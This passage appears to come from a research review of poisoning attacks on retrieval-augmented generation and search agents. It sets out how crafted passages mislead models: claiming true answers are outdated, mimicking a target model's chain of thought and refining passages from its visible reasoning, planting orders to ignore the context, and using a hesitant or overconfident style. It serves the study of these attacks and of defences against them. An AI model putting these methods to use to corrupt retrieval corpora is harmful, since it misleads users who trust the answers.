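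Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, found a similar pattern with passages that name the right answer and call it a misconception. Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17.1 points on average across three datasets and four models. Keeping the denial but not naming the right answer lowered it by less. Extra clean passages made little difference. As the number of retrieved passages rose from one to 20, the success rate went from 87% to 93% on Mistral-7B and from 86% to 83% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although many of the added passages may not have contained the right answer.

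No single word seems to make the model believe the crafted passage. When Zhang and colleagues deleted "outdated" or "latest" from their fixed template, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% and 91%, respectively. Lu and colleagues combine a similar story about updated information with a claim that several sources agree on the new answer.

### Lower figures in later tests

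Other researchers have since tested both attacks and found much lower success rates, even on some of the same models.

| Attack and model | Test | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, GPT-4o | Original | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| AuthChain, GPT-4o | Zhurekbay and colleagues | 51% | 67% | 38% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten), GPT-4o | Original | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten), GPT-4o | Zhurekbay and colleagues | 44% | 57% | 36% |
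| AuthChain, Llama3-70B | Original | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| AuthChain, Llama3-70B | Zhao and colleagues | 54% | 61% | 28% |

Stricter scoring may explain part of the gap for Zhao and colleagues, who required the response to endorse the false answer. It can't explain AuthChain's lower result in the re-test by Zhurekbay and colleagues, who scored responses by matching words, as the original study had. Zhurekbay and colleagues used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which removes some easy successes. But when Zhao and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own attack, its success rate fell by only two to four points.

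The attack's success also depends on which model writes the passage. In the AuthChain experiments, replacing GPT-4 with Qwen2.5-32B or Llama3-70B as the writer lowered success on HotpotQA by two to nine points. Most of the gap remains unexplained. The original success rates of 77.8% to 87.0% look more like the result of a favourable set-up than typical rates.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested both attacks on newer models, four of them small or inexpensive and four larger. AuthChain's average success rate fell from 73.9% on the first group to 49.3% on the second, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. The gap between the attacks was widest on GPT-5.5, where AuthChain succeeded on 38% of Natural Questions items, 47% of HotpotQA items and 29% of MS MARCO items, compared with 76%, 91% and 69% for CorruptRAG.

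The researchers suggest that a model with more knowledge can recognise a false claim about the past but cannot rule out a recent change. This agrees with the calculation above, but the pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o resisted CorruptRAG better than the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did. Word matching may also inflate the high figures.

### Facts that should not change

A passage claiming that the answer has changed should fail when the fact cannot change. In the calculation above, if only one in a million answers of a given kind ever changes, the odds against the claim are about a million to one. Well-known constants such as the speed of light should be difficult targets, but none of these studies sorts its failures by type of fact, so we don't know how much harder such constants are to target.

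Some published attacks suggest that a model can be misled even about facts that do not go out of date. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini accepted that the centre of heredity in a cell is the mitochondrion, although the textbook answer is the nucleus. In another, it accepted that Brazil hosted and won the first World Cup, which Uruguay hosted and won in 1930. New research can correct a historical or scientific claim, but a careful reader would want much better evidence than one undated sentence.

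Measured attack success varies by dataset. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AuthChain succeeded on 58% of Natural Questions items and 63% of HotpotQA's, but only 33% of MS MARCO's. Without an attack, the system answered 87% of the MS MARCO questions correctly, compared with 66% and 68% on the other two sets. Better legitimate passages or better-known answers may have protected the MS MARCO questions. But CorruptRAG succeeded on 60% of them, so the protection seems to depend on the kind of false claim.

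### Two attackers and one question

A question worth attacking may attract several attackers, such as rival companies that each want their own product recommended. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks against each other in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In each round, two or more attackers promoted different false answers to the same question.

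Most of the attacks succeeded much less often when they competed with one another. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 74% alone to 8% under competition without access to the retriever, and from 84% to 12% with access. GASLITE, the optimiser from Ben-Tov and Sharif's study, fell only from 87% to 58%. AdvDecoding, which generates readable passages optimised for retrieval, succeeded 49% of the time alone, far less than either version of PoisonedRAG. Under competition it succeeded 11% of the time, slightly more than PoisonedRAG without retriever access. An attack's success rate when used alone therefore does not predict whether it will win against others.

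Chen and colleagues also gave each attack a strength score θ, estimated from its wins and losses. Under their model, attack i beats attack j with probability

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

GASLITE's score was 1.69 and that of PoisonedRAG without access was −0.23, which gives GASLITE an 87% chance of winning.

Much of the competition between attacks happened at retrieval. When GASLITE was the only attack, its passages filled the whole context, so each attacker evidently planted several passages per question. When attacks competed, GASLITE's passages were still retrieved almost as often, while most of PoisonedRAG's were no longer retrieved. Attackers who plant one passage each would not crowd one another out so easily, because five retrieved passages leave room for two crafted ones, and the model would then have to choose between them.

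Chen and colleagues came closer to this case by placing one passage from each attack directly in the context. GASLITE still won most often, so its advantage did not come from retrieval alone. The order of attack also mattered. An attack called ContentPoison succeeded on 10% of questions when it and a rival added their passages at the same time, on none when it went first, and on 40% when it went second and had access to the rival's text.

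The seven attacks did not include AuthChain or CorruptRAG, so nobody knows what happens when two passages claim that the same answer is outdated but give different replacements. If both attackers wanted the same false answer, their passages would probably reinforce each other, because models respond strongly to repetition.

### Authority bias or reasonable trust

*One Shot Dominance* attributes part of AuthChain's success to authority bias, a concept from research on how people respond to experts. Its evidence is the models' answers, which don't show why the models gave them. A model could also give the same answers because it has learned that recent, well-sourced text is usually right.

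RAG depends on models being able to believe one passage over several others. If a company appointed a new chief executive yesterday, the correct answer may appear in a single announcement, while older pages and the model's training all name the previous one. A CorruptRAG passage creates the same situation with a false announcement. The real and false announcements may look identical, and a model that sees only the text cannot check whether the company published it.

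A fairer test would mix genuine and invented updates written in the same style and measure whether models can tell them apart. The AuthChain and CorruptRAG studies used only invented updates, so a model that rejected every correction found in only one passage would do very well in them. But after a company changed its chief executive, that model would keep naming the former one until enough other pages reported the change.

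## How explicit reasoning changes what the model accepts

Most tests so far used models that answer immediately after reading the retrieved passages. In retrieval-based reasoning, the model writes out steps before answering, and these could make a crafted passage less or more effective.

Explicit reasoning might help a model resist a poisoned passage, because a model that works through passages one by one can notice that two of them disagree or that one contains instructions instead of evidence. But if the poisoned passage is already written as a chain of reasoning, the model might adopt some of its steps, including the one that dismisses the legitimate passage.

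Both effects fit into one formula. Let n be the chance that the model's reasoning notes the conflict between passages, a the adoption rate when it does, and b the adoption rate when it doesn't:

adoption rate = n·a + (1 − n)·b

Suppose, using invented values, that the model adopts the crafted passage's answer 20% of the time when it notes the conflict between passages (a = 0.2) and 80% of the time when it doesn't (b = 0.8). Raising the share of cases in which it notes the conflict (n) from 0.3 to 0.7 then lowers adoption from 62% to 38%. But if the crafted passage also gives a reason to set the honest passage aside, a might rise to 0.7. Adoption would then be 73%, even though the model notes the conflict 70% of the time.

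### AdversarialCoT

Song and colleagues designed AdversarialCoT (CoT stands for chain of thought) to exploit the target system's reasoning. The attacker first asks the system a few questions and reads how it reasons. Song and colleagues found that advanced reasoning models tend to follow one broad pattern: they introduce the problem, go through the evidence, and then weigh it in a conclusion. A second language model writes a passage that follows the same pattern and concludes with the target answer.

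The attacker then adds the passage to the corpus, asks the target question and revises the passage based on what went wrong. If the retriever missed the passage, the attacker makes it more relevant to the question. If the model read it but still gave another answer, the written reasoning may show which evidence the model relied on instead, and the attacker revises the passage to counter that evidence. The researchers allowed up to three rounds of revision.

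The experiments used 100 questions from each dataset and targeted three large reasoning models from 2025. A dense retriever, Co-Condenser, returned the top five passages for each question, and every final answer was checked by hand. Each table cell shows the figure before optimisation, then the figure after it.

| Model and test set | Retrieval rate | Adoption rate | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
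| DeepSeek-R1, MS MARCO | 73% → 90% | 47.9% → 74.4% | 35% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Natural Questions | 91% → 99% | 30.8% → 66.7% | 28% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1, HotpotQA | 85% → 94% | 45.9% → 79.8% | 39% → 75% |
| Qwen3, MS MARCO | 76% → 91% | 52.6% → 78.0% | 40% → 71% |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 88% → 95% | 38.6% → 77.9% | 34% → 74% |
| Qwen3, HotpotQA | 86% → 97% | 54.7% → 82.5% | 47% → 80% |
| GLM-4.5, MS MARCO | 75% → 92% | 38.7% → 56.5% | 29% → 59% |
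| GLM-4.5, Natural Questions | 90% → 97% | 23.3% → 53.6% | 21% → 52% |
| GLM-4.5, HotpotQA | 85% → 96% | 45.9% → 74.0% | 39% → 71% |

The row for GLM-4.5 on MS MARCO contains an error. A retrieval rate of 92% and an adoption rate of 56.5% give an overall success rate of 52%, not the reported 59%. Either the overall rate is seven points too high or the adoption rate should be about 64%.

Optimisation roughly doubled the attack's average success rate, from 35% to 68%, mostly by making the passage more persuasive. On MS MARCO, better retrieval alone would have raised success against DeepSeek-R1 from 35% to about 43% (0.90 × 0.479). The other 24 points came from the model adopting the passage's answer more often. Each round of optimisation raised success by less than the one before, while the cost grew quickly.

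Writing the passage in the form of reasoning was not very effective on its own against these models. Before any feedback, they adopted the target answer in 23% to 55% of the cases where the retriever returned the passage. The attack worked when the passage combined this form with arguments fitted to each model's objections.

### An instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model

To test whether reasoning matters, Song and colleagues also attacked two models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. The other is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on reasoning that the larger model had written.

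| Passage | Retrieval rate | Adoption, Instruct | Adoption, distilled | Overall, Instruct | Overall, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence falsehood | 99% | 32.2% | 24.2% | 32% | 24% |
| Instruction to give the target answer | 99% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 34% | 25% |
| Instruction plus an order to ignore the context | 95% | 68.4% | 33.7% | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG passage | 99% | 58.6% | 51.5% | 58% | 51% |
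| Reasoning-shaped, not optimised | 74% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 53% | 56% |
| Reasoning-shaped, optimised | 91% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 72% | 74% |

Adding an order to ignore the context raised the bare instruction's success rate by 31 points on the Instruct model but by only seven on the distilled one. The success rate of PoisonedRAG's plain false text was seven points lower on the distilled model than on the Instruct model, while that of the reasoning-shaped passages did not drop.

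With 100 questions, some of these changes could easily be chance. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the fall from 65% to 32% would be

√(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.32 × 0.68/100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. A fall of 33 points is almost five times that, so it is very unlikely to be luck. PoisonedRAG's fall of seven points is only about one standard error. The optimised passage's rise from 72% to 74% is a third of one, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 14.

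Both models have identical retrieval rates, so the researchers probably tested them on the same questions. If so, results for each question could narrow these margins, but the paper reports only totals. The totals are enough to show that the distilled model resisted the blunt order far better. They give almost no support to the claim that reasoning makes a model more open to text that resembles reasoning, since the unoptimised passage succeeded on just three more questions with the distilled model.

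Even the result for the blunt order has two possible explanations. The distilled model may have recognised the order as out of place while reasoning through the passages. Or it may be less likely to follow instructions in general, because instruction tuning rewards a model for doing what its prompt says and the distilled model was trained differently.

### Persuasive text that the retriever misses

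On the distilled model, unoptimised reasoning-shaped text had an adoption rate 24 points higher than PoisonedRAG text, but it was harder to retrieve. Its overall lead was therefore only five points, which is within sampling error. Song and colleagues note that the passage contains connecting phrases unrelated to the question. Such phrases would weaken its match with the question's vector.

The two adoption rates cover different sets of questions, which left this comparison undecided on the Instruct model. On the distilled model, the reasoning-shaped passage was more persuasive than PoisonedRAG's text on the same questions in this sample. It succeeded on 56 of the 74 questions for which the retriever returned it, while PoisonedRAG succeeded on 51 of all 100, and so on at most 51 of those 74. The smallest possible margin, five questions, could still be chance.

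*Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a forerunner of this attack. It used a more fixed reasoning template and made retrieval easier by allowing up to five attempts per question to get a passage into the top five. The passages had a retrieval rate of 89% and succeeded on 56% of questions with the Instruct model and 61% with the distilled one. The two papers report identical figures for the older attacks. Without feedback from the model's answers, passages written in the form of reasoning beat PoisonedRAG on the distilled model by five to ten points.

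The introduction to the AdversarialCoT paper gives a much larger improvement over existing methods, up to 23%. This is the gap between 74% for the optimised passage and 51% for PoisonedRAG, whose passages did not get this optimisation. Song and colleagues explain that their feedback method works on text written as reasoning, and they leave comparable revisions of the other attacks to future work. But an attacker could probably revise ordinary false passages too, because a model's response to one can also show why it failed.

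It is hard to guess how much the same optimisation would help PoisonedRAG. On the distilled model, it gained AdversarialCoT 18 points, but about 13 of these came from better retrieval, which PoisonedRAG doesn't need. If PoisonedRAG's adoption rate rose by 5.6 points, as AdversarialCoT's did on that model, its overall success would be about 57%. If it rose by 26.5 points, as AdversarialCoT's did against DeepSeek-R1 on MS MARCO, overall success would be about 77%.

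Extra attempts can also succeed by luck, because the researchers left some randomness in the models' answers. If an attacker tried four passages, each with an independent 51% chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.49⁴). The real effect must be much smaller, because attempts on the same question are far from independent. The paper does not state whether the final score comes from a fresh run or from the response that ended the revisions.

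### Does the model mistake the passage for its own reasoning?

The 2025 paper suggests that the attack might work because the passage resembles the model's training signals, leading the model to treat the text as reasoning it has already done and continue from the false conclusion.

Some evidence from outside poisoning research makes this plausible. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found them much worse at spotting a wrong chain of reasoning than at solving the same question from scratch. When the researchers inserted irrelevant thoughts into the models' reasoning, larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

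Other results do not fit this explanation well. The Instruct model was not trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it adopted the unoptimised reasoning-shaped text nearly as often as the distilled model did (53 questions versus 56). If resemblance to the model's own reasoning were the main cause, the gap should be wider. In the earlier work, every attack also became less effective as the distilled model grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas larger models were no better at recovering from inserted thoughts.

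*Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) put retrieved passages directly into the model's reasoning. The models became more robust to noisy passages and usually answered better, whereas misleading passages should have done more damage if models trusted whatever appeared in their reasoning. However, the noise came from an ordinary BM25 search, not from passages written to deceive.

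Another, simpler explanation is that a chain of reasoning is longer than a bare claim, repeats the target answer and gives supporting details. After revision, it also explains away the genuine evidence, much as CorruptRAG and DenialRAG passages do, and those attacks work on models that answer directly. A test that put the same facts and rebuttals into an ordinary encyclopedia paragraph would show how much the reasoning format adds, but neither paper includes one.

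### Switching reasoning on and off

Comparing two separately trained models mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of training. Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, which removes most of that problem. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B both ways on 6,828 multiple-choice science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short statements for each question, some helpful and some misleading, and the prompt presented them as background before the question. The table gives the share of correct answers.

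| Background text | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Hunyuan-7B, off | Hunyuan-7B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| One misleading statement | 76.2% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Two misleading statements | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| One misleading and one helpful statement | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The paper concludes that thinking amplifies the harm, and scores did drop more with thinking on. One misleading statement lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16 points with thinking and 10 without. But the thinking model started with a higher score and still gave more correct answers in every row except one. A user who expects an occasional false passage would therefore still do better with reasoning on, at least on these questions.

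The last row is the closest to single-passage poisoning, where one crafted passage often appears alongside one honest passage that answers the question. With both statements present, reasoning recovered most of the loss on Qwen3-8B and all of it on Hunyuan-7B. This is some evidence that models can use reasoning to compare sources. However, the misleading statements were general errors about the subject, averaging about 34 tokens, and nobody had revised them to defeat a particular model.

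*IRB* (2026), which builds factual tests automatically, also found that reasoning models made fewer errors than other models when retrieval failed. Failed retrieval usually brings irrelevant text, which should be easier to reject than a confident false answer to the exact question. Reasoning models may also depend less on retrieved text of any kind. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave ordinary retrieved documents to three pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The instruction-tuned models showed modest, fairly reliable gains, while the reasoning models gained little and sometimes did worse.

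A smaller comparison on newer models, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), found no clear effect from reasoning. Each model was shown a document that gave a wrong answer to a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document in 284 of about 600 responses with thinking off and 262 with it on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the numbers were 286 and 298. A third of the prompts told the model to answer only from the document, and it nearly always did, so these totals could hide a moderate difference on the other prompts.

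Training a model to reason over search results does not reliably make it more sceptical. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one assertion in a passage to support a false answer, then tested 15 systems on questions that each system had answered correctly without documents. The prompt allowed the models to trust their own knowledge over the passage. On trivia questions, seven API models adopted the false answer about 10% of the time on average, and four small open models about 25%. Four search agents, trained by reinforcement learning to search and reason, adopted it about 38% of the time.

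The researchers warn that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the agents' training, since the systems differ in other ways. The main runs also kept answers short, which left little room for written reasoning. Still, an agent rewarded for answering from search results could learn to trust them too much, because the results it sees in training are rarely written to mislead.

The prompt's wording also affected adoption, which rose by 11 to 14 points across three datasets when the prompt told the models to treat documents as the main authority even if they seemed mistaken. Models can still be misled when told to be sceptical. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions in one test correctly without documents, but only 42.0% when the context contained misleading text and the prompt urged scepticism about it.

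### Noticing a conflict without resolving it

In the formula at the start of the section, n is the chance that the model notes a conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to n in five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers chose questions that every model could answer correctly on its own, added a plausible document supporting a wrong answer, and asked for a short justification with each answer. On every question set but one, the models gave the document's answer most of the time.

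Only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The documents misled the models most often on the psychology questions, where the models also flagged conflicts least often, so a convincing falsehood seems to make both a warning and a right answer less likely.

For every model, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Detecting a conflict may therefore protect the model, but this correlation doesn't prove it, because a model that has learned a fact well may be more likely both to flag the conflict and to answer correctly. Some responses, especially from Gemini and the Qwen model, flagged the conflict and still adopted the document's answer, which Luo and colleagues call flagged adoption.

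Gemini and the two open-weight models also mentioned conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so the user would see a confident false answer but not the only warning. This test gave the models only the false document, and adding an accurate passage might have prompted more objections.

Visible reasoning may reveal little about why a model followed or rejected a document. Jeripity Venkata collected 71 pairs of responses in which the same model, given the same question under different prompts, followed a false document once and rejected it once. With phrases that attribute a claim to a source removed, the two chains of reasoning in each pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. Pairs that reached the same answer scored 0.82, and pairs on unrelated questions scored 0.14.

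In one pair of responses, Claude was asked about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Both responses cited the same facts about his comet and his guitar teaching, but one accepted the document's claim and the other rejected it. Only GPT-4o's reasoning differed reliably between accepting and rejecting the claim, though most models contributed ten pairs or fewer. The models' confidence ratings were slightly more informative than their arguments. On obscure facts, models were more likely to follow the document when they reported low confidence.

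### What the attacker has to see

AdversarialCoT depends on this written reasoning. The attacker must read it, see which passages the retriever returned, and get each revised passage into the corpus before asking again. Someone with an account on a company's internal assistant might manage this. An attacker who plants text in Wikipedia could not if the target system updates its copy only once a year. If a product hides its reasoning, the attacker loses the most useful feedback.

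If reasoning is as uninformative as Jeripity Venkata's pairs suggest, hiding it may hinder the attacker less than one would expect. The attacker could still tell from the final answer whether a revision had worked. Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who sees only the answer, so how much the reasoning helps the attack is unknown.

An attacker without access to the target model could optimise a passage against another model and hope it works on the target. Song and colleagues tested all 18 combinations of dataset, source model and a different target model. Success fell in 15 of them and rose in the other three, all on Qwen3, the easiest of the three models to mislead.

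The largest fall was for passages optimised against Qwen3 and used on GLM-4.5 with Natural Questions. The paper reports a change of −65% without specifying whether this means percentage points or a proportional fall. The passages had a 74% success rate on Qwen3, so their rate on GLM-4.5 would be 9% on the first reading and 26% on the second. With unoptimised passages, GLM-4.5 gave the target answer on 21% of the same dataset's questions, so three rounds of optimisation against Qwen3 gained the attacker little or nothing in this case.

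Passages transferred better on MS MARCO and HotpotQA, where moving them from DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3 changed their success rates by only −6% and +9%, respectively. The high success rates in AdversarialCoT's main results therefore apply to an attacker who can practise on the target system or on a model that shares its weaknesses.

### True facts in a disruptive style

A passage may disturb a model's reasoning without giving it a false answer. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) had a language model rewrite documents in either a hesitant or an overconfident tone while keeping names, dates and places the same. The hesitant version presents the evidence as incomplete and in need of checking, while the overconfident version presents the matter as settled and discourages further thought.

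Researchers altered one of five passages and tested three agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching. Reflexion adds a step in which the model criticises its own work, and Tree of Thoughts explores several lines of reasoning at once. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the hesitant text with questions from HotpotQA, and gave Qwen3-32B the overconfident text with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark.

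| Agent design | Correct, hesitant text | Tokens used, hesitant text | Correct, overconfident text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 84% → 83% | 2,100 → 4,300 | 72% → 55% |
| Reflexion | 87% → 85% | 4,500 → 13,100 | 75% → 58% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 89% → 88% | 15,200 → 32,400 | 78% → 62% |

The hesitant passage hardly changed the answers but at least doubled the number of tokens the agents used, partly because they kept searching for confirmation. Reflexion was affected most, probably because its self-criticism picked up the doubts in the passage. With the overconfident passage, the agents used slightly fewer tokens but made many more mistakes. A crafted passage can therefore do damage by raising computing costs, which a test that counts only wrong answers would miss.

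Zhou and Wang describe these passages as factually accurate, which is only partly right. In their example, the hesitant version gives the film director Scott Derrickson's correct birth date but adds that the records behind it are fragmentary and that others have recently questioned it. These claims about the evidence are new, and nothing suggests that they are true. A fact-checker might catch them by checking every sentence, but not by comparing only names and dates.

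The results also look preliminary. According to the appendix, implementation details will follow once the experiments are finalised, and the paper describes a confidence score falling below zero, which its formula does not allow. The broad finding that a doubtful tone makes agents work longer needs to be replicated in a study that reports the number of questions and the uncertainty in its results.

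The hesitant text makes the agent's reasoning repetitive, so Zhou and Wang built a monitor that checks the agent's output instead of the documents. It measures how similar successive searches are, how often the agent hedges, and whether its reasoning drifts between topics. When set to catch 95% of attacked runs, the monitor raised false alarms on 6.2% of normal runs, compared with 42.0% for a simple step count, which also flags questions that are just difficult. Zhou and Wang did not test the monitor against an attacker who knows about it and writes to avoid it.

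## What happens when the model searches more than once

In most of the systems described so far, the retriever runs once, on the user's question. When the model searches repeatedly, it writes the later queries itself, so the attacker has to craft the passage before those queries exist. A query with different wording may not retrieve the crafted passage, and the new results may contradict it. But a passage the model reads early can influence what it searches for next.

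On simple factual questions, the first effect seems stronger. In a direct comparison using the same passages, the attack succeeded about half as often with repeated search as with plain RAG.

### Queries the attacker did not write

The question part of the earlier toy passage weighs twice as much as the payload, and the passage has a cosine of 0.89 with the user's question. If the agent's next query has a cosine of 0.6 with that question and differs from it in a direction unrelated to the payload, the passage's score falls to 0.89 × 0.6, or about 0.54. Honest pages on the new query's subject would probably outrank it. When an agent's queries move away from the user's wording like this, it is called query drift.

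Some systems limit the drift. The search system studied in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), for example, sends the user's original question to the retriever along with each new query. If the encoder averaged the directions of the question and the query, the combined text would have a cosine of 0.89 with the original question, and the crafted passage would score 0.80 instead of 0.54. This design may help keep searches on topic, but it also lets the retriever keep finding a passage written for the original question.

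The agent's queries can also drift towards the passage. An agent that wants to check a false answer may put that answer in its next query. A query that gives equal weight to the question and the payload has this cosine with the toy passage:

(2 + 1) / (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.95

That is higher than the score for the user's own question, so a search meant to verify the claim may return the same passage again. The repetition could make the model more likely to accept the claim, since Schuster and colleagues found that repeated text strongly influences models even when it comes from a single source.

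Xu and colleagues point out that an attack that succeeds on one search request may still fail across a whole search, because the agent writes the later queries and decides when to stop. Their attacker supplies a tampered retriever and leaves the corpus unchanged, whereas the attacker in this report adds a crafted passage. They trained the retriever to return unhelpful passages over successive rounds whenever the question contained a trigger, such as the word "author". On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the trigger lowered a score for overlap with the right answer by 18.8 to 30.9 points out of 100. An attacker who controls the ranking can keep unhelpful passages at the top as the queries change, but one who can only add a passage has to predict the queries.

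### One question, two outcomes

To answer the earlier HotpotQA question about when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born, an agent has to find Thom Yorke's name and then his date of birth.

Suppose the attacker writes a passage for the whole question and gives a false date. The first search may well return it, because the query and the passage both mention Radiohead's singer. The agent could accept the date and stop. If it searches again, its query will name Yorke, and several accurate pages will give his real date of birth, 7 October 1968. The crafted passage then has more competition than it would in a single search on the user's question, which might return pages about the band that don't mention the date.

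Suppose the passage falsifies the first step instead and describes the band's guitarist, Ed O'Brien, as its singer and songwriter. If the agent accepts this, it searches for O'Brien's date of birth, and accurate pages give 15 April 1968. The final answer is wrong even though everything the second search returns is true. Those pages may call O'Brien a guitarist, but the agent may miss the mistake because it is looking for a date.

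The second attack would probably fail on a band this famous, because most models know who its singer is. It should work better on obscure people and places. The attacker also has less choice of target answer, because it has to match what the genuine pages contain about the wrong person. None of the experiments below compares the two kinds of passage, so it is unclear how often an early falsehood redirects a search.

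### The same passage in both systems

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compares plain RAG with a system whose model could search any number of times, using the same crafted passages in both. The test used 921 Natural Questions items, one crafted passage per question, and the full corpus of 2.68 million passages. Each search returned ten passages. Both systems ran GPT-5-mini with the same reasoning setting, so the model and its reasoning effort can't explain differences in the results.

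Korn tried two kinds of passage with the same false answers. One stated the false answer plainly in an encyclopedia style, and the other was the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, which calls the right answer outdated. The attack rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

| Measure | Plain RAG | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without an attack | 92.0% | 92.4% |
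| Success of plain false passage, if retrieved | 49.3% | 14.9% |
| Success of CorruptRAG passage | 81.9% | 43.8% |
| Median time per question | 6.4 seconds | 11.0 seconds |

The agent's first search returned the CorruptRAG passage for almost every question. Query drift therefore did little to protect the agent at that stage, and most of the agent's advantage must have come from what it did after retrieving the passage.

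The advantage may be larger than the table suggests, because Korn's success count seems to include many responses that gave both answers without choosing. Korn used separate runs of GPT-5-mini to judge the responses to all 921 questions. By that count, the CorruptRAG passage succeeded 764 times in plain RAG and 423 times in repeated search. In the same judgements, GPT-5-mini applied the stricter label "incorrect" to only 668 responses (73%) in plain RAG and 270 (29%) in repeated search.

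Korn suggests that an agent that searches more than once takes something like a majority vote among its sources. This is plausible, but the study does not analyse which documents the agent relied on. More legitimate text may not be enough on its own to stop an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' one-step test, CorruptRAG usually still succeeded when five extra legitimate passages were added per question, although the test used an older model.

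Calling the right answer outdated helped the attacker about equally in both systems. Among questions where the retriever returned both kinds of passage, the CorruptRAG passage, which makes this claim, had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than the plain passage in standard RAG and 30 points higher in repeated search. The plain passage rarely fooled the repeated-search agent, so the 30-point increase nearly tripled the attack's success rate.

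When the agent gave a wrong answer, it often repeated the attacker's reasoning. Phrases such as "outdated" and "latest data" appeared in 63% of its incorrect answers, compared with 34% in plain RAG. Korn interprets this as a sign that repeated search amplifies persuasive wording. But the agent gave far fewer incorrect answers, so the phrases appeared in about 170 incorrect answers, compared with about 227 in plain RAG. Perhaps repeated search corrected the errors the model had little argument for and left the ones where it had accepted the attacker's explanation.

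Searching more often could also expose an agent to more crafted text. *SoK* warns that every retrieval step is another chance to encounter it. If each search had an independent 30% chance of returning a crafted passage, three searches would return it at least once 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Extra searches barely raise the chance of exposure if the first search almost always returns the passage.

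Korn's plain false passage provides a rough test of whether later searches help the attack, because the first search missed it for about 355 questions. The agent gave the target answer to only about eight of these. Plain RAG gave it to about seven, even though the passage never reached the model, so those answers must have had another cause. Later searches therefore seem to have added almost no successful attacks. However, most of the questions needed only one fact, and an agent that has to search for several different things might retrieve more planted text.

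The study tested only one model, and only on questions for which an ordinary search had already found a relevant honest passage. A second search would help less if the corpus contained few such passages. Korn's attacker also wrote for a system that searches once and did not try to influence the agent's next query.

### One unreliable page in a search agent's results

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents on real Google results with one added page. Its 300 test cases were divided equally among misinformation, planted instructions, advertising, biased claims and harmful advice. For each case, a language model wrote an unreliable page, and the software inserted it after the five genuine results of the agent's first search. The page didn't have to rank in the search, so the results measure something close to adoption rate.

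Across 17 models, the average success rate was 63.1% in a system that searched once and 49.3% in one that let the model search up to three times. Some of the models were also tested in a "deep research" system, which splits the question into smaller queries and reviews the results before deciding whether to continue. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini, a model from April 2025.

| System | All five risks | Misinformation | Planted instructions |
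|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 90.5% | 96.7% | 88.9% |
| Up to three searches | 77.8% | 90.6% | 79.4% |
| Deep research | 57.4% | 77.2% | 9.4% |

The overall figures overstate how well repeated search protected against false information. Attack success fell by 20 points overall between the second and third rows, but about 14 of those points came from planted instructions. Misinformation still worked in more than three quarters of cases.

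The choice of model mattered more than the choice of system. With up to three searches, the unreliable page misled Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, in 4.6% of cases, the lowest rate that Dong and colleagues report. It would therefore be unwise to apply GPT-4.1-mini's figures to current products.

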